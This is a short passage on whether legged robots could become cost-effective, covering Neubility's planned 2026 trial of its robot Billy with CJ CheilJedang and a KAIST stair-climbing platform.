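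Legged robots could still become the cheaper option if one model could do enough different jobs for makers to produce it in very large numbers. Nobody has yet shown this, or shown that Billy saves money. Neubility plans to test Billy with the food company CJ CheilJedang in the second half of 2026. iNews24 expects such trials to measure success rate, speed and safety, and to compare costs with those of existing automation.

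KAIST's 2025 platform has already climbed stairs. If v0.9 carried a 20 kg load up stairs, that would make a much better case for using legs.
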